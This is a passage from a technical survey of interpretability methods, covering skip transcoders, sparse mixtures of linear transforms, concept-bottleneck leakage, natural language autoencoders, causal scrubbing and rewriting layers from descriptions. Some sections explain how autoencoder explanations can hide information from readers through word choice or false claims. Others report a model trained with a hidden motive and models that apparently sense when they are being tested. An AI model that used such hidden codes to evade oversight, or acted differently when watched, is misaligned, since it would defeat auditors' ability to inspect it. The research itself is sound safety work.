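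McDougall and colleagues trained the Gemma Scope 2 transcoders and CLTs with and without skip connections, and found that the connections lowered the FVU at a given L0 for both. In their attribution graphs for the prompt "The National Data Authority (N", transcoders with skip connections also needed fewer latents to account for a given share of the total influence.

They take needing fewer latents as a sign of quality, and it may be one, but fewer would also be needed if the skip matrices did more of the computation. A skip connection is linear, so a graph can include it in its edges. The effect of latent $s$ on a later latent $t$ through one skip matrix is $e_t^{\top}W_{\text{skip}}\,d_s$, apart from normalization, and it needs no node of its own. A chain of several latents, each with a label that someone could check, can become a single edge with a numerical weight.

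### Sparse mixtures of linear transforms

A middle way is to have many linear maps and use only a few on each token. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, a preliminary report from Anthropic, call their version a MOLT. It computes

$$f(x) = \sum_t \phi(e_t\cdot x - b_t)\;U_tV_t\,x.$$

The factor $\phi(e_t\cdot x - b_t)$ is a single number that determines whether transform $t$ is active and how strongly, much like the activity of a latent. A latent would multiply this number by a fixed direction, whereas a transform multiplies it by $U_tV_tx$, which depends on the input. $U_t$ and $V_t$ are narrow, which limits the rank of their product.

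The motivation came from Anthropic's work on how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers. The transcoder had represented addition with latents for individual sums, such as one for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. Other research suggests that models arrange numbers geometrically, so that one simple transformation can handle many sums. Representing sums individually gives the right answers but misses that structure and requires an enormous number of latents.

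The best MOLTs for Haiku combined transforms of five ranks, from 512 down to 32. Each time the rank halved, the number of transforms doubled, so each group had the same total rank. On Haiku's middle layer, the smallest MOLTs had a lower reconstruction error at a given L0 than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much compute. The largest of these transcoders had about 10 million latents. Lindsey and colleagues note that the transcoders had almost stopped improving with size, possibly because they were poorly tuned.

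Comparing at a given L0 favors the MOLTs, though, because each active transform counts as one, whatever its rank. The average rank in the mix above is about 83, and the higher-rank transforms are active more often, so ten active transforms could easily have a combined rank of 800. A reader would have to examine far more to understand ten transforms than ten latents.

The training penalty is similarly lenient. Each transform's penalty is its activity times $\|U_tV_t\|_F$, the square root of the sum of its squared singular values. A transform of rank 512 whose singular values are all 1 has a penalty of $\sqrt{512}$, or about 23, per unit of activity. If 512 separate transforms of rank 1 did the same work, their total under a simple L1 penalty would be 512. Training therefore favors bundling many operations into one transform, whether or not they belong together.

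Lindsey and colleagues also compared MOLTs and transcoders with the same number of parameters, which is fairer, and the MOLTs still did significantly better. They then tested whether the substitutes respond to small changes in input as the MLP does. Using the 18-layer model that Ameisen and colleagues studied, they computed the Jacobians of the MLP and each substitute on the same inputs and measured their cosine similarity. MOLTs agreed with the MLP substantially better than transcoders with the same L0. Larger transcoders agreed less well than smaller ones, even though they were trained to be more accurate, while MOLTs' agreement was more stable across sizes.

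This fits the rank argument and is better evidence than a low reconstruction error. Researchers can also add Jacobian agreement to the training loss. But Jacobian agreement doesn't show that anyone understands the transforms, since the original MLP would score a perfect 1.

Explaining a transform requires describing when it is active and what it does. Describing when it is active was about as easy as for transcoder latents. For example, one high-rank transform is active on periods, and another on Spanish text. Describing what a transform does was much harder. Lindsey and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream before and after the MOLT, and looked for the pairs of latents that each transform connected most strongly. They found the results difficult to interpret, probably because superposition produces many strong connections that play no real part in the computation.

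They had more success with attribution graphs, which show only the connections that matter on one prompt. Some transforms in these graphs performed computations that made sense. Others were active on key words such as "is" or "Assistant" and carried many edges for no obvious reason. In one case, a latent for France activated a latent for Paris through a transform for France, which seems to add little to the explanation.

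An automated interpretability score would cover only the description of when a transform is active. For example, a transform could be a skip connection that switches on for Spanish text, with a rank-512 matrix that performs most of the MLP's computation on that text. The description "active on Spanish text" could earn a high score even if nobody knew what the matrix was computing.

### Mixture of Decoders

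Oldfield and colleagues developed a similar method independently. Their Mixture of Decoders, or MxD, first computes a dense vector of hidden units, $z = \phi(E^{\top}x)$, with as many units as the original MLP and usually the same kind of nonlinearity. It then applies a few of its many linear "experts" to that vector:

$$\text{MxD}(x) = \sum_n a_n W_n^{\top}z, \qquad W_n = D\,\text{diag}(c_n),$$

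where only the $K$ largest coefficients $a_n$ differ from zero. Storing a separate matrix for each expert would take trillions of parameters, so all experts share the matrix $D$. Expert $n$ only rescales its columns by the numbers in $c_n$. If none of these numbers is zero, the rescaling can't change the rank, so every expert has the same rank as $D$. In the trained layers, the experts' ranks averaged 99% of the maximum.

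Oldfield and colleagues trained 108 sparse layers for four models, the largest being Llama 3.2 3B. MxDs preserved the models' predictions better than transcoders and skip transcoders at every sparsity tested. With few active experts, their reconstruction error was up to ten times smaller than a transcoder's. Individual experts were about as good as transcoder latents at detecting known categories, such as the topic of a news article, and at steering the model's text.

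But because the experts share $D$, the formula simplifies to

$$\text{MxD}(x) = (C^{\top}a) * (D^{\top}z),$$

where the rows of $C$ are the vectors $c_n$ and $*$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The second factor, $D^{\top}z$, is an ordinary dense MLP of the same shape as the original. If its weights equal the original's and the first factor consists of ones, the MxD reproduces the original MLP exactly. For instance, if the dense part outputs (10, 4) and the experts together contribute (1, 1), the result is (10, 4), and it makes no difference which texts the experts are active on.

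Several of the paper's results look like what this kind of copying would produce. An MxD preserves the model's predictions about equally well with few or many active experts, which would be surprising if the experts did most of the computation. For Llama, the error was almost ten times smaller when the dense part used the same type of hidden unit as the original MLP. The MxDs also learned a "shared expert" that is active on every token and performs a common base transformation, which Oldfield and colleagues compare to the skip connection in a skip transcoder. Varying $K$ at random during training can prevent the shared expert from forming, with a small loss of accuracy, but the dense part remains.

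None of this proves that the dense part copies the MLP. Comparing $D^{\top}z$ directly with the MLP's output could show whether it does. Until someone makes that comparison, the low error is evidence about the whole layer, and the probing and steering results are evidence about the experts.

Lindsey and colleagues suspect that low-rank transforms have narrower and more interpretable roles than full-rank ones. They learned of MxDs when they published their own report, and they say that MxDs and their own method need more comparison.

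### Side channels in concept bottleneck models

Researchers have argued for years about a similar bypass in interpretable classifiers. A concept bottleneck model classifies an input in two steps. To identify a bird in a photo, it first predicts human-named concepts, such as black wings or medium size, and then predicts the species from those concepts. If the second step has no other information, a user can see which concepts led to the answer. The user can also correct a wrong concept and get a new prediction, which researchers call an intervention.

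Usually the list of concepts is incomplete. The photo contains information about the species that the concepts don't, or in symbols,

$$I(Y; X \mid C) > 0,$$

where $Y$ is the species, $X$ the photo, $C$ the concepts and $I$ the mutual information, a measure of how much one thing tells you about another. No classifier that uses only the concepts can recover this information, so its accuracy suffers.

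Many designs therefore give the second step more than the concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) reports that they typically compute $f(\hat{c}, \psi(x))$, where $\hat{c}$ holds the predicted concepts and $\psi(x)$ is an unconstrained summary of the input. This side channel has the same role as a skip connection but doesn't have to be linear.

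Information can also get through the concepts. Most models pass on a probability for each concept instead of a yes or no, and the exact value can encode other information. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) discusses a model that must decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even but has concepts only for 3 and 4. With yes-or-no concepts, a 7 and an 8 look the same, since both are neither 3 nor 4. With probabilities, an 8 might get 0.04 for "is a 3" and a 7 only 0.01, and the second step can learn to use the difference. Someone reading the explanation would see only that both concepts are absent. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures this leakage as the information the probabilities give about the answer beyond what the yes-or-no values give.

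Espinosa Zarlenga tested how much a side channel can carry on a standard set of bird photos, using only 22 concepts. A model whose second step had learned from the true concept labels, which keeps leakage low, identified 47.6% of the birds. A model with a side channel of 500 extra units identified 73.3%. The two models predicted the concepts almost equally well, scoring 93.9% and 93.7%, where guessing would give 50%. Anyone who judged the models by their concept scores would have seen no loss of interpretability, even though the side channel raised bird identification by 26 percentage points.

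One remedy is to train the second step on true labels, as in the first of these models, but this loses accuracy when concepts are missing. Another is to have language models or other large models propose more concepts, but the resulting classifiers still tend to be less accurate than ordinary opaque ones. Researchers also penalize leakage during training or try to measure it, but measuring it is difficult because the mutual information between high-dimensional vectors can only be estimated.

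Espinosa Zarlenga thinks that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. A concept model with a side channel can still explain part of its prediction, and the alternative explains no more and is less accurate. What matters is that the model uses the concepts it has. To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}_y\big(f(g(x \mid C := c)),\, y\big)\big],$$

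which is the classification error after someone has set every concept to its true value $c$. (Here $g$ computes everything that the second step receives, including the side channel.) Without this term, correcting the concepts in the model with 500 extra units hardly helped. With it, corrections raised the accuracy considerably. The 73.3% comes from the model trained this way.

Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights behind each species in this model and in the low-leakage one, and on average 4.3 of the five were the same. Two low-leakage models with different random starting values shared 4.5, and without the extra loss term the overlap was only 2.0. This suggests that the model uses the concepts in much the same way as the low-leakage one. The comparison is weak evidence about the side channel, because 500 small weights can easily have a larger combined effect than five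 large ones.

The claim that the low-leakage model explains no more is also debatable. Its concepts may be too few to explain what makes a bird a particular species, but they account for nearly everything its second step does, including its mistakes. The side-channel model is more useful to someone who wants to identify birds, but a transcoder's purpose is to explain predictions that the language model already makes.

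Interventions can't determine how much information passes through the side channel, either. In another experiment, Espinosa Zarlenga took an ordinary network with no bottleneck, assigned one neuron to each of the 22 concepts, and trained it with $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$ but without any loss for predicting concepts. The neurons tracked their concepts fairly well, with an average score of 81%. Setting them to the true values improved the classification, so the network passed the intervention test even though its other neurons could carry any information.

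## Can a readable text explanation carry information that readers cannot see?

In a concept bottleneck model, the exact probability of a concept can carry information that the concept's name doesn't. Prose can hide even more information, because a writer can word the same statement in many ways and can use false statements to stand in for true ones. The problem became practical when *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced an Anthropic method that explains activations in English instead of with a dictionary of latents.

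A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. The verbalizer turns an activation into a short text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

### From activation to text and back

Both models start as copies of the target model, whose activations the researchers want to explain. The verbalizer gets a fixed prompt with instructions to describe a vector. The activation $h$ replaces the vector that would normally represent the token at one position in the prompt. The verbalizer then writes an explanation $z$ of four or five short passages, totaling fewer than 500 tokens.

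The reconstructor keeps only the target model's layers up to the one that produced $h$. It reads the explanation inside another fixed prompt, and a learned linear map with an added constant converts its activation at the last token into the reconstruction. Training minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{h}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim \text{AV}(\cdot\mid h)}\ \big\|h-\text{AR}(z)\big\|^2,$$

where AV is the verbalizer and AR the reconstructor.

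The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, because its output is a sequence of discrete words and gradients can't pass through the choice of a word. It writes several explanations of the same activation, and training makes those with smaller reconstruction errors more likely.

This doesn't work from scratch, because the verbalizer has never received a mid-network activation in place of a token and writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start, in which they give Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and ask it to guess what a language model is "thinking about" at the end of each one. They train the verbalizer to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the guesses. Claude never sees the activations, so its guesses are based only on the text.

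Papers on NLAs report the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is 1 minus the FVU. The warm start typically reaches an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

### Why the objective permits a private code

Suppose a model has only two activations, (10, 4) for texts about taxes and (3, 7) for texts about cooking. A truthful verbalizer writes "taxes" for the first and "cooking" for the second. Another verbalizer writes "dogs" and "chess". If its reconstructor has learned to turn "dogs" into (10, 4) and "chess" into (3, 7), both verbalizer-reconstructor pairs score perfectly.

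The same holds for any one-to-one rewriting $\pi$ of texts into other texts. If the verbalizer applies $\pi$ to everything it writes and the reconstructor first undoes it, the result is

$$\text{AR}\big(\pi^{-1}(\pi(z))\big) = \text{AR}(z),$$

so the error doesn't change. The reconstruction objective has no preference for the version whose plain meaning is true.

A true explanation can also contain a hidden code. If the verbalizer chooses between two equally natural synonyms at 20 places, its choices can distinguish $2^{20}$, or about a million, activations, while the text still reads as ordinary English.

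In practice, the reconstructor is a language model that already associates the word "taxes" with the concept, which should make plain English easier to learn than a code. The warm start and a penalty on the verbalizer for moving far from its warm-start writing also help keep the text readable, but they don't check whether it is true. In early runs without the warm start, the text from some NLAs became garbled while their FVE increased. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think enough training would probably produce hidden encoding even with the warm start, though they haven't observed it.

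Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, observed private codes in small artificial settings. Dingeto generated stories and marketplace scenes from templates, so that every statement could be checked exactly, then changed one stated value at a time to see which statements the reconstruction depended on. In all five standard training runs, the reconstruction depended heavily on some false statements.

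Dingeto then swapped in a new reconstructor that had never trained on the pair's texts. In the positions that carried codes, the share of statements that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True statements kept their effect, so the new reconstructor wasn't simply worse. In the marketplace setting, one code used a value that the target model hadn't read yet when it produced the activation, so the explanation could not have been reporting that value.

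### Paraphrasing, shuffling and translating

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by altering explanations before passing them to the reconstructor. A rewrite that preserves the meaning should destroy any information hidden in the wording. Paraphrasing the text, reordering its bullet points and translating it into French caused only small drops in FVE, and the drops didn't grow during training. Removing contradictory claims or summarizing the text in two or three sentences lowered FVE much more, but those changes also remove visible content, so the larger drops aren't clear evidence of a code.

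An independent test gave similar results. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, examined a public NLA for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. Another model paraphrased explanations from 60 conversations. The median paraphrase moved the reconstruction by 2.1% of the distance to the reconstruction for a different conversation, whereas shuffling the words moved it by 15.2%. Denamganaï had expected to find a private dialect but concluded that there was little of one. However, about 5% of the paraphrases moved the reconstruction by more than a quarter of that distance, and the reason was not apparent from reading them.

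These tests are good at finding codes in the choice of words but can miss codes in the choice of claims. If "dogs" stands for taxes, the reconstructor can probably still decode a paraphrase about canines or a French translation about *chiens*, because it responds to the false meaning and not to the exact word. Dingeto's swap to an independent reconstructor can detect such a code, and so can comparing the claims with the original text.

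An explanation can also carry information past the reader by quoting the original text. Because the reconstructor is made from the target model's own layers, it can use the quoted text to repeat much of the original computation. The reader sees the quoted words but learns nothing about what the activation represents. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. A reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no explanation, reached an FVE of 0.64.

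Bazzani and Mossing's ordinary NLA copied at most short phrases, with an average longest match of 2.8 tokens. A version that received activations from 12 consecutive positions copied 11.2 tokens on average and had an FVE of about 0.8. They don't consider the copying a major problem yet, because the 12-position version did about as well as the ordinary NLA on most of their other tests.

### Invented details

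Explanations often contain false statements about the text. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet about a man who grabs a carrot, the NLA's explanation correctly suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit", but also quoted a line about wearing a white jacket that wasn't in the prompt.

For the Opus 4.6 NLA, about 64% of claims about a text's themes were true, compared with 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about specific details. Most of the false claims were related to the text. For example, the NLA named a particular Korean chronicle when the text discussed Korean historical records but not that chronicle. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, while writing quality declined.

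Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also deleted claims one at a time. Deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting related false claims worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. These differences were too noisy to make the reconstructor very useful for checking individual claims. It works better to check whether a claim recurs in the explanations of neighboring tokens, since recurring claims are more likely to be true.

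### Starting from false explanations

Other researchers tested how much the truth of an explanation depends on Claude's initial guesses. They trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's published code and changed only the warm start. The control used ordinary guesses. For the other NLA, they told Claude to identify the features that matter for predicting the next token, then write something related to them but entirely false. Claude mostly complied. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, it wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages.

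After training, the researchers ran both NLAs on 1,000 new texts. Claude Opus 4.8 split the explanations into claims and scored each claim against the original text, with partial credit. The researchers call these scores plausibility, because a claim can be true of the text without being true of the model's computation.

| Warm start | FVE before reinforcement learning | FVE after | Plausible claims before | Plausible claims after |
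|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guesses | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False statements | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning almost eliminated the difference in how well the two NLAs reconstructed activations, but the second NLA's claims remained less plausible than the first's, and 99.3% of them were implausible. Training on reconstruction made the control's claims less plausible.

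Reinforcement learning removed some kinds of false content. In one variation, every initial guess ended with a call for the destruction of Carthage. This sentence disappeared within 100 training steps, about an eighth of the total. In another, Claude worked a love of Carthage into its guesses, and after 200 steps only 0.6% of explanations still mentioned the city. Explanations were limited to 150 tokens, and a sentence that is the same for every activation wastes some of them. A false statement that varies with the activation can help the reconstructor, so training can leave it in place.

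The false claims may not fully explain the high score, however. Even when lying, Claude almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and an NLA trained only on the final paragraph of Claude's guesses, the one about the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67. The high score could come from a few true details among the false claims. It could also come from false claims that vary systematically with the text, which would be a private code like the one in the "dogs" example. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. Either way, the score is very weak evidence about whether most of the explanation is true.

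The experiment used one small model and little training data, and even the control was much less accurate than Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6. Yet that more accurate NLA had a lower FVE, 0.61, which is further evidence that fidelity and truth can come apart. (Comparisons of FVE between different models are rough, though.)

### Identifying without describing

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that we should expect this from a test based on reconstruction. They imagine an activation explained as one that occurs on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and reflects the model's decision to soften bad news. The first part of the explanation identifies the activation, and the second describes what it does. If the first part is enough to rebuild the vector, one could delete the second, or replace it with a claim that the model is estimating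 the reader's social class, with little or no drop in the score.

The second part can affect the reconstruction, but the score then depends on where its words move the vector, not on whether they are true. Šekrst and Geld interpret the deletion experiment in the same way. There is no reason for a measure of truth to score related falsehoods higher than unrelated ones, but a measure of closeness would. The deleted claims were all about the text, so the experiment tested no claims about what the model was doing with it.

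A high score doesn't guarantee a true description, and Denamganaï measured how often the two diverge on the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA. In all 320 comparisons in the first test, the reconstruction from the correct explanation was closer to the original activation than the reconstruction from a different activation's explanation. The right activation could be picked out of 40 using its explanation 95% of the time, compared with 2.5% by chance. Denamganaï also cites Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method and found the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time.

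The second test compared each explanation with versions in which another model had changed one claim, for example by replacing "trademark" with "copyright". The original beat these versions 60.2% of the time, which is not clearly better than the 50% expected by chance (95% confidence interval 47 to 73%). The altered explanations were still almost exactly as good at picking out their activation from the 40. On average, changing one claim increased the angle between the reconstruction and the true activation by 0.06 degrees, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees.

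This is strong evidence on identification but weaker on truth. The second test covered 35 conversations and assumed that the original explanations were true. NLAs for this model make many false claims, so some comparisons may have been between two false ones, which would push the result toward 50%.

Dingeto's audit of a released NLA for the same model also supports this conclusion, using a different method. Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims to false ones, and only about 2% of the changes noticeably affected the reconstruction. The 2% figure is a lower bound, because the test also missed most cases of a topic that the activation was known to encode. Many of the specific facts seem to be largely absent from the activation, which left little information for the verbalizer to describe or for the reconstructor to check the claims against. The score depended mostly on the general subject of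 the text.

### Training the model so that claims can be checked

Dingeto's reply to the problem is to change the target model. The method, RECAP, adds small linear predictors to the model during training. Each reads an activation and predicts a chosen fact about the text, such as whether a certain word has occurred recently. The combined objective is

$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(\theta) + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\phi}\big(h(\theta),\,y\big),$$

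where $\theta$ is the language model, $\phi$ the predictors, $y$ the true facts and $w$ a weight. The first term is the usual loss for predicting the next token. The second makes the model keep the chosen facts in a form that a linear predictor can read.

In the artificial settings, new NLAs trained on such models stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a small language model, where 44 to 46% of the words the NLA reported were in the text, compared with about 6% without RECAP. Some false words still affected the reconstruction.

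A separately trained linear probe was more reliable, ranking a true claim above a false one 96.5% of the time, compared with 82.3% on the ordinary model. Dingeto then inserted false words chosen to preserve the reconstruction score as well as possible. The probe still ranked the claims correctly 95.2% of the time, but it fell to chance on the ordinary model.

RECAP makes individual claims checkable without relying on reconstruction, but only if someone chose those claims in advance. On words outside that set, it gave the probe no advantage. Developers also have to include RECAP in training, so it can't help explain an existing model. And it shows only that an activation contains a fact. In Dingeto's tests, altering the activation barely changed the model's behavior, so the model may not use the facts it stores there.

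### Rewarding accurate claims

Bazzani and Mossing tried to improve the explanations. After ordinary training, they trained for another 50 steps with an added reward from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8, which checked claims against the text and likely continuations. This substantially increased the share of true claims about the text and did little harm elsewhere. When they used the reward throughout training, false claims also became rarer, but mainly because the explanations became vague. The judge ignored claims about the model's internal state because it could not check them, so the improvement may not extend to those claims.

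They also built tests that resemble the work of auditing a model. In one, Qwen3-8B had to infer a writer's native language, a blogger's age or the period of a book. It was usually more accurate when it read NLA explanations of its own activations than when it read the text itself. These explanations evidently contain useful information in a form that another reader can use, which a purely private code would not. (The verbalizer is itself a language model, though, and could have inferred some of this information from clues in the activation.)

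All test scores improved during the first 100 training steps. After that, the scores for revealing how the model solved math problems and identifying a book's period fell, even though reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training may replace information useful to auditors with information more useful for reconstruction. A developer who chose the NLA with the highest FVE could therefore end up with a worse auditing tool.

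### What NLAs have been useful for

NLAs have been most convincing as a source of hypotheses that researchers can test in other ways. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Explanations showed that it represented the user as a Russian speaker well before it answered. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples had translated questions but untranslated answers, and they then found such examples. The discovery didn't depend on every sentence in the explanations being true.

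Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes a more systematic test. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive, and an automated auditor tried to find it without access to the training data. The auditor succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) and less than 3% without one, even with other interpretability tools. The NLA had started as a copy of the altered model, so some of what it wrote may have come from its own weights and not from the activation. This matters for claims about what a particular activation contains, but not much for discovering the motive.

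Anthropic also uses NLAs to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested. The explanations suggested this suspicion on 16% of runs in a test of destructive coding and on 26% of problems in a standard programming benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. The measure rose when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered the model toward awareness of being tested, and tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that the activation might encode only how artificial a prompt looks, which would change in the same way. They add that auditors most need such explanations when they suspect deception, which is also when independent confirmation is hardest to get.

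Editing an explanation can partly confirm it. In the couplet about the carrot, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the explanation, along with related words, and reconstructed the activation from both versions. They added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation at the end of the first line. With this steering, the model ended its rhyme on "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Unlike the reconstruction score, this test checks the explanation against the target model's behavior.

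## Which tests show that the explanation itself does the work?

Besides editing an explanation, researchers can remove its opaque part, rebuild the computation from the description alone, apply the same method to an untrained network, or change the input.

### Removing the opaque part

The most direct test is to remove the opaque part and see how well the rest performs, as Marks and colleagues did with error nodes. But later components may then fail only because their inputs are unfamiliar, as the commenter on the Gemma 2 2B study objected.

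Whether a dictionary passes the test also depends on what replaces its error. In the (10, 4) example, the dictionary reconstructs (9, 1), and a later neuron becomes active when the second coordinate exceeds 2. If the researcher sets the error to zero, the neuron stays inactive and the dictionary fails. But suppose the average error over many inputs is (0, 2). Adding this average to the reconstruction gives (9, 3), so the neuron is active and the dictionary passes, although the average contains no information about this particular input.

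Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) recommends a third option, resampling, which replaces a component's activation with its activation on another, randomly chosen input. Researchers who call a component unimportant usually mean that it carries no relevant information, not that the model would work with zeros in its place. A resampled activation has the usual size and variation but no connection to the current input.

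Geng, Zhang and colleagues studied how much replacements can distort an evaluation in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026). They worked with circuits, here meaning small sets of connections that are meant to account for a model's behavior on one task. To score a circuit $S$, they replaced the signals on all other connections and compared the resulting next-token probabilities $p_S$ with the full model's, $p_M$:

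$$F(S) = -\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_M(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_S(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

They also counted how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full model on 100 new prompts, always using resampling. On one task, completing a range of years, they counted valid completions instead. They then looked for pairs of circuits of the same size in which the one with the better score $F$ did worse on the new prompts.

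Four automated methods for finding circuits in ordinary language models produced such reversals in 13 to 24% of pairs, even when both measurements used resampling. Most were minor, and the better-scoring circuit was only about one or two percentage points worse on average. Some disagreement is normal when one measure compares probabilities and the other compares answers.

The researchers made several circuits by editing a known circuit for the task with years. When they scored these circuits using zeros instead of resampled signals, the share of reversals, in which the circuit with the better score was actually worse, rose from 4% to 53%. In those reversals, it was worse by 26 points on average.

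To test whether the altered inputs were responsible, Geng and colleagues selected 100 pairs from the automated methods that were in the wrong order on both sets of prompts. They restored some of the full model's original signals and recomputed the scores without changing the circuits. For 96 pairs, at least one such restoration corrected the order on both sets. For 60 pairs, it was enough to restore about 5% of the groups of connections, typically the signals into a single component.

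This is good evidence that altered inputs contribute to wrong rankings. But it doesn't show that altered inputs cause 96% of wrong rankings, because the researchers chose persistent cases and tried up to 50 random restorations on each. Restoring signals also gives a circuit information it was supposed to do without. And the "better" circuit in each pair is only better under resampling, which alters the inputs too. Resampling didn't protect against the problem in this experiment, since restoration corrected 49 of the 50 reversals that occurred under resampling.

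If performance drops a lot after someone removes an error term, the result is ambiguous. A small drop is easier to interpret, but a circuit can also perform well because it happens to suit the replacement signals.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research used resampling to test whole hypotheses about how a model works. A hypothesis is a simple diagram of steps, plus a list of which part of the model does each step. For example, suppose a model checks whether either of the first two numbers in its input is greater than 3. The hypothesis might be that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the results, and part C is irrelevant.

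If the hypothesis is right, A's activation on the input (5, 6, 7) should be interchangeable with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because the first number is greater than 3 in both. C's activation can come from any input. Causal scrubbing starts at the output and works backwards, choosing replacements at random from those the hypothesis allows. It then measures how much of the model's performance remains.

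Redwood Research applied this test to a small model that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The hypothesis was that two attention heads check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of both kinds, while a third checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. A version that also specified where the first two heads get their information recovered 88% of the model's performance, and a version that specified this for the third head instead recovered 84%. Specifying both recovered 72%. For induction heads in a two-layer language model, a simple account of the mechanism recovered only 35%, and adding several more pathways raised this to 86%.

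However, a hypothesis that merely restates the network passes perfectly. Suppose that for every part of the model, the hypothesis contains a step that computes exactly the same vector. The method may then replace an activation of (10, 4) only with another (10, 4). Two different inputs rarely produce identical activations, so the method almost always has to reuse the original input. The model's output then stays the same, and the hypothesis recovers 100% of the performance. This hypothesis is the straightforward explanation from the beginning, a complete trace of the network.

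In the same way, an error term goes untested if the hypothesis includes its exact value as an important step. The test replaces the error only if the hypothesis marks it as unimportant. Redwood Research did this for one head in the parentheses model by writing its output as a simple function of the share of opening parentheses plus a remainder, then taking the remainder from other inputs. A causal scrubbing score therefore means little unless we also know how many replacements the hypothesis allowed.

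Some false hypotheses also pass. Causal scrubbing can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023) also describes cases where the replacements improve the model's results on some inputs and worsen them on others, so the average stays the same. A commenter on that post pointed out that the method can tell one sorting algorithm from another only if the hypothesis divides the algorithm into several steps.

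Few researchers adopted causal scrubbing. Buck Shlegeris, one of its developers, later suggested that this was partly because the method makes explanations look bad, and said the explanations really are unimpressive. Shlegeris thought the main contribution was a set of negative results that led the group to stop working on interpretability. Another commenter replied that the method was useful for very small models, including one for modular arithmetic whose explanation held up quite well.

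### Rebuilding a layer from written descriptions

A method can't score well by restating the network if its explanation consists of ordinary sentences and a separate reader has to do the computation from them. Paulo and Belrose tried this in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*. They trained a skip transcoder with 32,768 latents, 32 of them active on each token, on the MLP in the sixth layer of Pythia-160M. An automated pipeline wrote a one-sentence explanation of each latent from texts that activated it.

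They then replaced the transcoder's encoder with a language model, Llama 3 8B. For each latent, Llama read the explanation and a passage, and predicted on a scale from zero to ten how active the latent would be on the last token. They corrected these predictions and passed the 32 largest corrected values to the decoder, which produced the layer's output. Testing 10,000 passages took about 327 million predictions.

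Inserting the ordinary transcoder alone raised the model's loss to that of a Pythia checkpoint with 25% of the training. When Llama predicted all the latents from their explanations, the loss rose to that of a checkpoint with 10 to 15% of the training, about the same as setting the layer's output to zero. A predictor that ignored the explanations and predicted that every latent was inactive would have done almost as well. An SAE on the residual stream gave similar results.

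The main reason is that nearly all latents are inactive on any given token, so even a small error rate produces many false activations. If Llama recognized inactive latents 99% of the time, it would still activate about 320 of them by mistake, ten times the number that should be active. Its actual rate was around 80%, so it produced more than 6,000 false activations per token.

EleutherAI, the research group to which Paulo and Belrose belong, reported the same problem for an SAE on Gemma 2 9B. About 50 of its 131,000 latents are active at a time. Llama used the explanations to identify fewer than half of these, and a 10% error rate on the inactive ones amounts to 13,000 false activations. Keeping only predictions with more than 99.9% confidence still left about 170 latents, which rarely included an active one. Even when the researchers told Llama which latents were active, its predictions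 of their activation strength had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the true values.

The correction that Paulo and Belrose applied, quantile normalization, keeps the order of the predictions for each latent but changes their values so that they are zero, low or high as often as the latent's true activity is. An average latent is active on only 0.1% of tokens, so almost all predictions become zero. This removes most false activations, but also many correct ones. Without the correction, the model did about as badly as one that has hardly begun training.

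The normalization was also imprecise because it relied on 10,000 predictions per latent, and an average latent is active in only about ten of those cases. When the researchers matched the predictions to the empirical distribution instead, the rewritten model did better than one with the latents set to zero. They expect that ten times as many predictions would also help, but this was too expensive to test.

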